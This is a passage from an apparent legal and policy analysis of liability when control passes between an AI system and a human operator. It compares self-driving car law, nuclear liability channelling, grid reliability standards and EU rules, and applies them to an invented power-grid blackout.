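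A person may take over when the situation is already dangerous. Section 47(3) therefore extends the immunity to offences that result from something the car did before the takeover. The person loses this protection if the offence also results from their own driving after the takeover and that driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Under section 51, defendants who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that section 48(1) has not removed their protection. If they rely on the exception for a car that failed to cope safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The difference is sensible, since a person knows whether they were in the driving seat but can hardly know whether the software met its technical requirements. But whether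 someone was the user-in-charge at the relevant time may depend on a few seconds, and the defendant then relies on the car's records being accurate.

### Three collisions

Suppose a car approaches roadworks that it cannot handle and issues a valid takeover request with a ten-second transition period.

If the car hits something six seconds later, before the person has taken over, the person does not answer for the driving, even if they could have taken over by then. They were still the user-in-charge, so section 47(2) protects them, and section 48(1) does not apply because the ten-second period was still running. The car was supposed to drive safely throughout that period, and the self-driving entity has to explain to the regulator why it didn't.

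Suppose the person takes over at seven seconds and the collision comes at eight. They stopped being the user-in-charge when they took control, so their immunity depends on section 47(3). If the car had already drifted into the path of a lorry, and no competent driver could have corrected that in one second, the person is immune and the entity again has to explain. If the lane was clear until the person swerved, they answer as any driver would. Oddly, someone who responds early gets only conditional protection, when they would have had complete protection if they had kept reading until the ten seconds ran out.

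If the collision comes at twelve seconds and nobody has taken over, section 48(1) removes the immunity and the person answers as a driver. Under section 49(2), they are not treated as having steered the car into the obstacle. A court would judge them as it would a driver who did nothing during a warning. However, the car was also supposed to cope with a person who did not respond. If it drove into the roadworks at full speed, section 48(2) restores the person's immunity, and the question is again whether the self-driving entity is responsible. If it slowed and stopped as designed, and a pile-up followed, the person still has no immunity.

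The case is harder if the person takes over at nine seconds and the car hits an obstacle at eleven because of a manoeuvre it began at five. The car's act causes the harm, as section 47(3) requires, but the harm occurs after the transition period. If the collision is the act that would constitute the offence, section 48(1) removes the immunity, even though the person responded in time and had been driving for two seconds. They could still defend themselves by showing that they drove as well as anyone could, but they would have to do so as an ordinary defendant, without the immunity.

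### Who pays the injured

All these immunities concern criminal offences. The earlier *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation. Under Part 1, the insurer must pay when an insured car causes an accident while "driving itself". The victim does not have to prove negligence or a software defect. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone liable under ordinary law, such as a manufacturer (HSF Kramer, *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, 2018).

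For a pedestrian, the moment of handover therefore matters little. The same insurer will normally pay if the car was driving itself or if the person driving was at fault. The moment matters more to the person in the driving seat, who can claim for their own injuries if the car was driving itself but generally cannot claim against their own insurer for injuries they caused. In the collision at twelve seconds, they could probably claim a reduced payment, because section 3 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* lowers the amount to the extent that the injured party caused the accident.

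This separation is one of the more useful ideas that infrastructure could borrow from car insurance. After a blackout, one party could pay customers first and recover the money later, so customers would not have to wait while the parties argued over who was responsible during a twenty-second period. The payments may be harder to fund, because a car insurer rarely faces 200,000 claimants from a single event.

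### Germany keeps the driver

Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), by contrast, a person who switches on a highly automated driving function and uses it remains the driver, even while the car steers. Section 1b allows the driver to turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must stay alert enough to take control without delay when the system requests it. They must also take over without a request if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended.

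The German statute requires the car to leave the driver enough time to take over, but does not specify how long. If a collision happened six seconds into the handover, the driver's fault would depend on how fast they could reasonably have responded, and they may have to explain why they took six seconds. A British user-in-charge can rely on the full ten seconds.

The duty to notice obvious circumstances is the larger difference. A German driver who sees smoke coming from the bonnet is not allowed to wait for a takeover request. This rule would be demanding in a control room, where there is nearly always some alarm and it is easy to say after an accident that a particular one was obvious. But it would hold operators responsible if they can see that the AI is failing and say nothing because the AI has not requested a takeover, whereas the British immunity would protect them.

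Section 63a requires the car to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. A rule that attaches responsibility to the moment of handover is of little use without a record of that moment, and the German legislature put both requirements in the same statute. A control room would also need to record which functions changed hands and which actions were still pending.

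### The UN rules of June 2026

International rules cover how engineers design a handover and leave blame to national law. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to give the driver at least ten seconds to take back control, according to the Department for Transport. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Other countries now treat the ten seconds as a benchmark.

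On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives that date for the announcement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the main duties. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their cars' performance on the road. The cars must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

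These rules depend less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's own reasoned case that its system is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, Japan's representative made that point to the forum in March. The draft that the Department for Transport described in late 2025 set no minimum transition period and left each manufacturer to justify its own. Officials amended the provisions on fallback and data recording shortly before the vote. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

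UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a week before the vote, the British government expected early 2027. Early 2027 is more likely for the regulation that Britain and the EU will apply, because countries normally have six months to object.

A transition period that the supplier has to justify would suit a power grid better than a universal ten seconds. Cancelling one switching action takes a few moments, but understanding an overload that is spreading across a region can take many minutes. However, the supplier would then be proposing when it stops being answerable, so a regulator would have to be especially skeptical of that figure.

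### A "computer driver" with a duty of care

Britain and Germany rely on statutes written for the purpose. In the United States, a person injured by a self-driving car may have to sue the manufacturer over a defective product, which can mean paying experts to find out what was wrong with the software. The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler approach, in which the law would treat the automated system as a *computer driver* that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver did something that would be negligent in a person, such as running a red light, the manufacturer would pay, and the victim would not have to identify the fault in the software.

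They add a grace period after a handover. For a short time after taking control, the human driver does not count as negligent for failing to avoid a crash, because someone who has just looked up from something else cannot yet know what is happening. The British transition period starts at the takeover request, but the grace period starts when the driver takes over, so it covers the harder variant above, in which the driver responds at nine seconds and the car hits something at eleven.

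A grace period should not excuse someone who takes over and promptly makes things worse, so a court would still have to distinguish a failure to rescue the situation from a new mistake. Comparing the AI with a human works well for red lights, where everyone knows what a careful driver does. It is less clear what a careful grid operator would have done with a combination of power flows that no operator had seen before, or one that gave a person ninety seconds to respond when the AI needed only one. A court might then have to ask whether the AI's action was reasonable for an AI, and the victim would again have to rely on experts.

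### How far Britain has got

The British immunity does not protect anyone yet. Sections 46 to 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not come into force when it became law, and the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of that year as the target for the detailed regulations. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported at the end of July that much of the framework still depended on those regulations. A permit scheme for taxi and bus services, whose passengers are not expected to take over the driving, has moved fastest and has been in force since May 2026.

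The rules for the handover itself remain largely unsettled. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on whether the rules should set a minimum transition period, and how long it should be. It also asked whether the type of request to take over should vary with the situation or the person, whether all makes of car should present the request in the same way, and whether users-in-charge need special training and how often. The entire scheme depends on drivers being able to resume control after turning to something else, and the department sought evidence on how well they can do this. By late July the government had not published a response.

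A separate consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), set out the draft safety principles that the government will use to decide whether a car can drive itself. Parliament must approve the principles before the government can authorise any car. The draft explicitly leaves out the safety of handing control back to a user-in-charge because other parts of the framework are meant to cover it. Parliament has therefore fixed the legal consequences of a handover before anyone has decided what makes one safe. A grid regulator could define a safe handover first and then set the legal consequences, since there are few control rooms and it can test handovers in each one.

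### Carmakers are retreating from handovers, for now

A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. In a Level 2 car, the system may steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and remains responsible. Several manufacturers have recently replaced Level 3 features with more capable Level 2 systems.

According to S&P Global (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, regularly switched off, and for a long time worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make the feature profitable. Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validating the system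 and limited customer interest.

Mercedes-Benz gave WardsAuto similar reasons for leaving Level 3 out of the new S-Class in the United States. The earlier version had been limited to 40 mph and to California and Nevada, and the company would have had to seek approval state by state. It still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW were leaving Level 3 for the time being.

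Others are moving in the opposite direction. General Motors plans to introduce a system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that lets drivers take their eyes off the road (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and wants to deliver cars with it in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

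S&P Global names liability as a major reason why Level 3 is spreading more slowly. The reasons it reports from BMW and Stellantis are about money, engineering and demand, though companies have little incentive to admit that they fear lawsuits. The withdrawals therefore do not prove that manufacturers will not accept responsibility. They do show that a manufacturer can instead sell much of the same convenience as Level 2 and leave the driver responsible.

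If responsibility passes to an infrastructure supplier only in AI control mode, the supplier can sell a system that officially stays in advice mode but produces so many recommendations so quickly that the operator can only accept them. A rule based on control would have to depend on who was actually selecting the actions, and a mode label would be poor evidence of that.

### The grid example

Under the crudest version of this view, the operator is to blame for the invented blackout because they had accepted control twenty seconds before the line tripped. That would be unjust if the operator never saw the switching action that the AI had already scheduled. Basing responsibility only on who had control when the action was chosen would be too lenient, because an operator who could see the pending action and had a button to cancel it would not have to explain why they left it alone.

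Section 47(3) works better because it covers both moments. The harm resulted from something the AI did while in control. The remaining question is whether it also resulted from the operator's failure, after 18:02:50, to act as a careful and competent operator would have. That again depends on the screen and the controls.

Applied in full, though, the British scheme could still leave this operator unprotected. The operator responded in time, but the line tripped ten seconds after the transition period ended. Section 48(1) removes the protection if the relevant act is the tripping of the line, whereas section 47(2) protects the operator completely if it is the scheduling of the action. In cars, an action usually follows so soon after it is scheduled that the distinction seldom matters. Control-room software can schedule an action minutes or hours ahead, so a rule for grids would have to specify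 which one counts.

The operator could also argue that the takeover request was invalid. A car must keep driving safely until the transition period ends, and an AI that requests a takeover with a dangerous action already in its queue has arguably not done the equivalent. A simpler argument would rely on Widen and Koopman's grace period, which would protect the operator until 18:03:20 if it lasted thirty seconds from acceptance.

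When an AI takes control, someone has to answer for its decisions. For self-driving vehicles in Britain, the public register would name the authorised self-driving entity. An electricity grid has no such entity, and either the AI's supplier or the grid company could be responsible. The view that responsibility passes with control establishes when the operator's responsibility ends, but deciding who takes it on requires a further rule.

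### What a grid has that a car does not

British law gives each car one user-in-charge and one self-driving entity, and only one of them controls the car at a time. On a power grid, the AI may control the voltage in one district while operators in two control rooms handle the power flows around it. Responsibility would have to pass function by function, and a takeover request would have to specify which functions the operator was accepting. Otherwise, an operator might believe they had taken back one substation when the AI had handed over six, and control the other five without knowing it.

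The rule also relies on the car being able to stop. Section 48 can take away the immunity of someone who doesn't respond, because the car must cope without them, usually by stopping. Railways come closest to this, since signalling systems stop trains when something fails, although stopping in a burning tunnel is dangerous. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a grid has to balance supply and demand every second. The nearest equivalent for a grid would be a cautious fallback, such as holding the last safe settings while a second operator or a neighbouring control room takes over. Unless an AI has such a fallback, the end of the transition period only sets the time after which the operator gets the blame.

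There is also a legal obstacle. The British immunity depends on nobody having to watch the car, but once the EU AI Act's oversight duties apply, grid companies will have to keep people overseeing AI systems of this kind. An EU country could still limit what those overseers answer for. It could not free them from watching, as Britain frees the person in the driving seat.

Finally, a car's mistakes tend to show within seconds, while a grid's can take hours. Suppose an AI controls part of a grid from 14:00 to 16:00 and relieves a series of small overloads by running down a large battery. It hands control back properly, and the operator accepts. At 17:30, with demand near its evening peak, a line fails and there is no stored power left to cover the loss. The blackout results partly from the AI's actions and partly from the operator's failure to notice the empty battery and buy power from elsewhere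 in the ninety minutes after the handover. By the time of the blackout, that operator may also have gone home and left the problem to the next shift.

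## The view that the operating organisation answers whoever was in control

In the battery example, an AI and two shifts of operators may all have contributed to the blackout at 17:30. One grid company employed both shifts, bought the AI and decided when it could run the network. On this view, the company answers for all the control decisions that afternoon, whoever was in control.

On this view, the company is responsible because decisions it makes well before any handover affect how likely the handover is to go wrong. It chooses the AI, sets the conditions for changing modes and the length of the transition period, and decides how many people are on shift. None of these choices depends on who has control at a given moment. The company also sees the results of hundreds of handovers, while one operator sees only a few.

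Ordinary law already makes the organisation answer in some cases. Under the rule of *vicarious liability*, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the rule requires an employee who was at fault, and an AI is not an employee, so the victim of an AI's mistake may have to prove that the organisation was itself careless in choosing or supervising the system. Making the organisation answer whoever was in control would remove this difference between victims of human and AI mistakes.

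Some companies already reason partly in this way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil distinguishes what an AI can do from what the company allows it to do. One of its systems, which helps engineers in oil and gas fields, could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The principle is that an AI should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to account for.

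Zheng and colleagues, however, place accountability with the organisation when it delegates full authority to an AI, but with the human decision-maker when the AI only advises. A company could then reduce its own exposure by keeping an overloaded operator nominally in charge. It would not have this incentive if it were accountable in both cases.

### How nuclear law makes one organisation pay

The most developed example of this approach is the law on nuclear accidents. It uses *channelling*, a rule that sends all claims for compensation to one party, whoever caused the harm. The two main treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make only the operator of a nuclear installation liable. "Operator" means the organisation that runs the plant, not the licensed person at the reactor controls. Victims must show that the accident caused their loss, but not that anyone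 was at fault. They cannot sue the manufacturer of a defective valve, even if the valve caused the accident.

The operator must carry insurance or other financial security so that money is available to compensate victims. In exchange for this strict liability, the treaties allow countries to cap what the operator owes. An amendment to the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, normally requires any cap to be at least €700 million per accident. Germany has no cap. After paying, the operator can recover money from someone else only if a contract expressly allows it or an individual intended to cause the damage.

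The United States reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can still sue a supplier or contractor, but the financial protection that the plant's owner must arrange covers those parties too. Lawyers call this *economic* channelling, because the money comes from one place even though several parties can be legally liable. In a serious enough accident, defendants must also give up most of their defences, which brings the system close to strict liability.

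Each large American nuclear plant carries $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

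### What would carry over to a power grid

A grid company could be the single payer. Customers know who it is, it can buy insurance, and it still exists after the shift ends. The American second layer is also worth copying, since grid companies that use similar AI could share the cost of a rare failure too large for any one of them. Each company would then help pay for the others' bad handovers, so each would have a reason to ask how the others run them.

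Strict liability is harder to apply to power grids than to nuclear plants. Radiation damage can usually be traced to one plant, but a blackout can start with a storm, a falling tree or a neighbouring company's mistake. Liability for every interruption would make the grid company pay even for those caused by weather. Liability only for interruptions that an AI caused would reopen the dispute over who was in control. A workable rule would cover interruptions caused by any control decision, human or automated. Customers would still have to show that a control decision caused the blackout, but not whether a person or an AI made it.

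In a cascading blackout, it may be hard to tell how much of the damage each grid company caused. If damage comes from several nuclear operators and nobody can separate their contributions, the treaties let the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Grid companies could adopt the same rule, but a small company might then have to pay for a failure that began in a large one, unless it could recover the difference afterwards.

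The cap and the near-total protection of suppliers exist because in the 1950s insurers had almost no experience of reactor accidents, manufacturers refused to risk bankruptcy over a single component, and governments wanted a nuclear industry. AI suppliers may make the same argument, but grids worked before AI, so a legislature has less reason to accept it.

### Grid standards in North America

Channelling concerns compensation, but rules for the North American grid already place penalties on organisations too. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves in the United States. NERC registers companies by what they do, such as operating transmission lines or balancing supply and demand, and each registration brings a set of duties. A "transmission operator" in these standards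 is a company. It must keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others, and the maximum penalty exceeds $1.5 million per violation per day.

A blackout in Florida in February 2008 illustrates this view. A field engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two layers of protection while investigating a faulty switch. A fault followed, and the disturbance cut off 3,650 megawatts of demand. The engineer's actions were central to the investigation, but the company was the registered organisation, and it paid $25 million to settle the case with FERC and NERC.

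Under the standards, a company faces a penalty for breaking a requirement, not for a blackout itself, so a blackout that results from an AI's unforeseen but compliant decision may lead to no penalty. The standards are also still written for human operators. Companies must fill their main real-time operating posts with people who hold a NERC certificate, which an AI cannot hold. This rule keeps a qualified person on duty but does not determine how much of the work that person does.

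NERC's recent statements on AI in operations are mostly about security. *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (NERC, 2025), prepared for an industry survey in July 2025, includes a scenario in which attackers corrupt an AI's training data. Autonomous voltage systems then drive the voltage controls of several transformers back and forth, and customers lose power. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th among the survey's 34 risks, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026). In a separate survey for NERC's *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025), respondents themselves added "governance issues for AI" to the list of emerging risks, but it did not become one of the report's five main risk areas.

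NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association that the grid's operating environment was changing faster than the security standards. Texas RE (2026), one of NERC's regional bodies, taught companies in March that AI is applied statistics and large-scale computing that "supports human decisions". That description fits advice mode well but omits the mode in which the AI decides.

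New rules for a new kind of risk usually require another type of organisation to register. Data centres, many of them built for AI, can disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly. NERC's proposed definitions, which PJM (2026) reproduces, would create the category of "computational load operator" for the entity that runs such a site. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM, which runs the largest US grid, each took proposals to FERC in November. No comparable category exists for companies that supply control-room AI, so the standards apply to them only indirectly, through their customers.

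A registered company can still plead that its equipment cannot comply. Revised security standards excuse a "responsible entity" from some requirements where its system lacks the capability. In a rule effective from May 2026, FERC accepted this exception but ordered NERC to write criteria for oversight, consistency and alternative safeguards. A similar limit would be necessary for AI, because otherwise a company could buy a system that cannot record its decisions and then use that defect as an excuse.

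### Duties on companies in Europe

Two EU directives from December 2022 also place their duties on organisations. NIS2, which covers cybersecurity, requires energy companies to take measures to manage risks to their network and information systems, including risks from suppliers. A company's management body must approve and oversee these measures and undergo training, and its members can be liable if the company breaks the rules. For the most important companies, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

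The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with other threats, such as natural disasters, accidents and sabotage. EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies it covers. A company has nine months from notification to assess its risks, and its duty to take protective measures begins a month later. It must also appoint a liaison officer as the authorities' point of contact, but the officer does not become answerable for the company's failures.

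Both directives generally require a company to make a first report within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, before investigators can establish which mode was active. Neither directive provides compensation for customers. NIS2 fits a cyberattack or a software failure better than an AI that works as designed but makes a poor decision.

Article 26 of the AI Act fills some of that gap. Besides assigning human overseers, the operating organisation must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties last through every change of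 mode, but an organisation can follow the supplier's instructions and still operate unsafely if the instructions are inadequate. For example, a company that uses the recommended sixty-second transition period has complied on that point, even if sixty seconds is too short.

### What security agencies advise

The most specific official advice for infrastructure companies is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the US. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance is not binding, but a regulator or court could use it to judge what a careful company would have done.

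CISA and its partners state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and they direct nearly all their advice to the organisations that own and run infrastructure. They want these organisations to agree in advance on who does what with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any contractor. In most circumstances, they advise against active AI control without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

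Under the recommendations that deal with changing roles, a company should set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. It should also log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. With conventional automation as an option, the AI does not have to hand control to an operator who may be overwhelmed. The separate identity would show whether a command came from the AI or from the person whose account it was using.

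The agencies also warn that operators may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it. An organisation can answer for lost skills in a way an individual cannot, because it decides how often its staff practise running the network by hand.

### Naming a person inside the organisation

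A company's responsibility can become so general that no one inside it feels responsible. British banking regulators faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers could say that decisions had been collective or that they had not known what was happening below them. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, requires a firm to decide in advance which executive is responsible for what.

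Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what that person is responsible for managing. The firm also keeps a *responsibilities map*, which must show, without gaps, how these roles and the reporting lines fit together. The regime has its own handover rule, but it covers posts that change hands every few years. When one senior manager replaces another, the firm must take reasonable steps to give the newcomer the information the job requires.

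When the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can find the manager guilty only if it shows that the breach occurred in an area the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped this before the regime began.

The case most relevant to AI is that of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A company in the same banking group had built and run the system and assured TSB it was ready. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable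 steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances.

There have been few such cases. A freedom-of-information request by the consultancy Bovill in 2020 found that the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, had opened 34 investigations into senior managers since 2016, one of which had led to a penalty. In that case, the two regulators jointly fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The low number could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are too difficult to prove. The TSB fines came more than four years after the failure, so a grid regulator should not expect the threat of a fine to replace inspection.

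For a grid company, the map is the useful part. One executive could be responsible for the rules for changing modes, another for staffing and training, and a third for purchasing the AI and approving updates. Their work resembles what Sharma and Pursiainen call "human-in-command", in which people set the AI's goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation without making each decision. The duty operator would not appear on the map. Unlike the captain or ship's master, the executives would answer for choices they had weeks to consider.

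### When the company cannot inspect the AI

A grid company may be unable to examine the model it is supposed to answer for if the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. Even with full access, the company might not be able to explain a particular decision. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, and a small company with few alternatives may have to accept what the supplier offers.

Updates make this worse. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells security services to utilities, points out that a supplier can update a model and change the recommendations on an operator's screen without triggering the utility's change procedure. NERC's standard for configuration changes relies on comparing a system with a recorded baseline, which a model update may leave unchanged. The utility could therefore have to answer for a version of the AI that it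 never approved.

A company can test a model without understanding how it works internally. It can run thousands of simulated handovers, refuse updates it has not tested, and keep the AI in advice mode until the results are good enough. CISA and its partners recommend that customers demand that suppliers explain how their products use AI, disclose signs that it may give bad advice or take inappropriate action, and let the customer switch AI features off. A company that cannot get these terms can decline to hand over control. This reply is persuasive for a large transmission company but much weaker for a small one whose only supplier builds AI into essential equipment. In that case, a regulator may have to test the product on behalf of many buyers.

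The objection is also stronger against blaming the company than against making it pay compensation. It may be unfair to blame a company for a defect that no reasonable test would have found, but it can still be fair to make it pay, because it chose to use the AI and benefited from it, and the customers had no say.

### Whether a fixed payer makes others careless

If the grid company always pays, the supplier may spend less on making its AI safe. *Recourse*, the right to recover a payment from somebody else, restores some of the supplier's incentive to invest in safety. Like a British car insurer, the company could pay first and then claim against a supplier whose product was defective. A large company can negotiate recourse in its contract, but a small one may need a law that grants it.

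India's 2010 nuclear liability law gave plant operators a stronger right of recourse than the nuclear treaties allow. Operators could recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment even if their contract did not provide for it. Foreign reactor manufacturers objected, and the large projects they had discussed did not go ahead, although prices and land disputes also played a part. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law and removed that right. An AI supplier facing a similar right could also refuse to sell, or raise its price. A refusal would do less damage to a grid operator than to a nuclear operator, because a grid can use a less autonomous system but a nuclear plant needs a reactor.

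Regulators can also penalise a party that does not pay compensation. In 1988 the US Congress allowed the Department of Energy to fine its nuclear contractors for breaking safety rules, even though the government covers their liability to accident victims. A grid regulator with similar powers could fine an AI supplier directly while customers continued to claim compensation from one company.

Employees have different incentives. A duty operator who never has to pay can still lose a job or a certificate, and also has an interest in keeping the system running. The greater risk is that the company dismisses the operator to restore its own reputation, which would recreate the moral crumple zone inside the organisation that was supposed to prevent it.

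### Grid companies often owe their customers little

Holding the grid company responsible will disappoint customers if the law lets it pay very little. American utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability for ordinary negligence. After New York's 1977 blackout, courts found that Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building during the blackout. But the state's highest court rejected his claim against the utility in 1985, because his landlord, not Strauss, had the contract for electricity in the shared areas. The judges feared that liability to everyone affected by a blackout would have no manageable limit.

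Germany caps liability at fixed amounts. A company owes a low-voltage customer at most €5,000 for property damage from an interruption, unless it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Its total liability for one event is also capped, at an amount that depends on how many customers are connected to its network. For a company with between 200,001 and one million customers, the total cap is €30 million, and it applies unless the damage was intentional.

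There are reasons for such limits. Grid companies must serve everyone, cannot charge a hospital or factory according to what it would lose in a blackout, and get most of their money from customers' bills. Unlimited liability might therefore raise those bills. But the limits date from a time when most interruptions had physical causes. They make less sense for a company that saves money by giving an AI control and leaves the risk with its customers.

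Combining these limits with nuclear-style channelling would be worse for customers than either rule alone. They could claim only from the grid company, and the company would owe only the capped amount. The company could then recover from the AI supplier only what it had paid, so the cap would protect the supplier too. A legislature that channels claims to the grid company should either raise the limit for control decisions or let customers sue the supplier for losses above it.

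### The grid example

In the invented blackout, the company is responsible from 18:00:00 onwards, and that does not change when the operator accepts control at 18:02:50. The regulator does not have to decide whether the relevant moment was when the switching action was scheduled or when the line was lost. It can ask why the company allowed the AI to request a takeover while an action was still pending, whether anyone had tested that situation, and how the company chose sixty seconds.

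A responsibilities map assigns those questions to particular people. The executive in charge of mode changes has to produce the tests and explain the decision. If the tests covered pending actions and the operator ignored a clear warning, the executive may have taken reasonable steps, but the company still answers to the regulator and customers. The TSB case suggests that the executive would have a poor defence if they had relied on the supplier's word that handovers were safe.

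Compensation depends heavily on where the blackout happens. If the company was in Germany, had half a million customers and was at fault, its liability would be capped at €30 million. That would be an average of €150 for each of the 200,000 customers who lost power, if each had suffered at least that much property damage. In New York, many would receive nothing from a lawsuit unless they could prove gross negligence. Under a channelling rule without such limits, the company would pay first and then try to recover the money from the supplier.

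In the battery example, the AI and both shifts worked for, or on behalf of, one company, so compensation does not depend on which of them made the decisive mistake. If the blackout spreads to a neighbour's network, however, two companies are involved, each with its own modes and operators, and customers need a rule for deciding which one to claim from.

The company can explain why it put the AI in charge and what it told the operator, but it may not be able to explain why the software chose that switching action or why it gave up control ten seconds later. The supplier may be the only one with the models, test results and engineers needed to find out, and a supplier that answers only to its customer has little reason to publish what it finds.

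## The view that the AI supplier answers while its system is in control

On this view, the supplier answers for whatever its AI decides while the AI is in control, and the duty operator and the operating organisation answer for the rest. There is a case for this if only the supplier can find out why its AI made a particular choice, such as tripping a line.

The supplier chose the training data, set the AI's goals and ran the tests. It also sees how the same software behaves for its different customers. A grid company that has a bad handover can change its own procedures, but the supplier can correct the fault for every company that uses the product, including those that have not had an accident yet. A supplier that pays for accidents has a reason to look for such faults early. Small grid companies would benefit most from this rule, because they can neither inspect the model nor bargain over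 the contract.

Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though Volvo had no such car on sale. Britain's rules on authorised self-driving entities and the American "computer driver" proposal also make the company behind the software responsible. No equivalent exists for control-room AI, so a claim against its supplier depends mostly on the law of defective products.

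### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machines or in the cloud, and the maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

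A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including their lapses of concentration. They must also consider the effect of any ability it has to learn after sale and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. That last test would apply to an AI that a grid company buys to prevent overloads.

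The recitals to the European Union's directive also cover the kind of learning machine that Matthias's responsibility gap concerns. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, the manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and suppliers of learning systems will surely use it. EU countries may remove this defence for specific types of product in the public interest, so a government could remove it for control-room AI.

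Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within the "manufacturer's control". A supplier that can still send updates has this kind of control, even while the duty operator runs the whole network by hand. The supplier's liability under the directive is therefore not limited to AI control mode, as it is under this view. A defective display that hides a pending action could make the supplier liable in advice mode too.

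A substantial change, whether from an update or from the AI's own learning, counts as a new release on the date of the change. A grid AI installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

### Proving that the AI was defective

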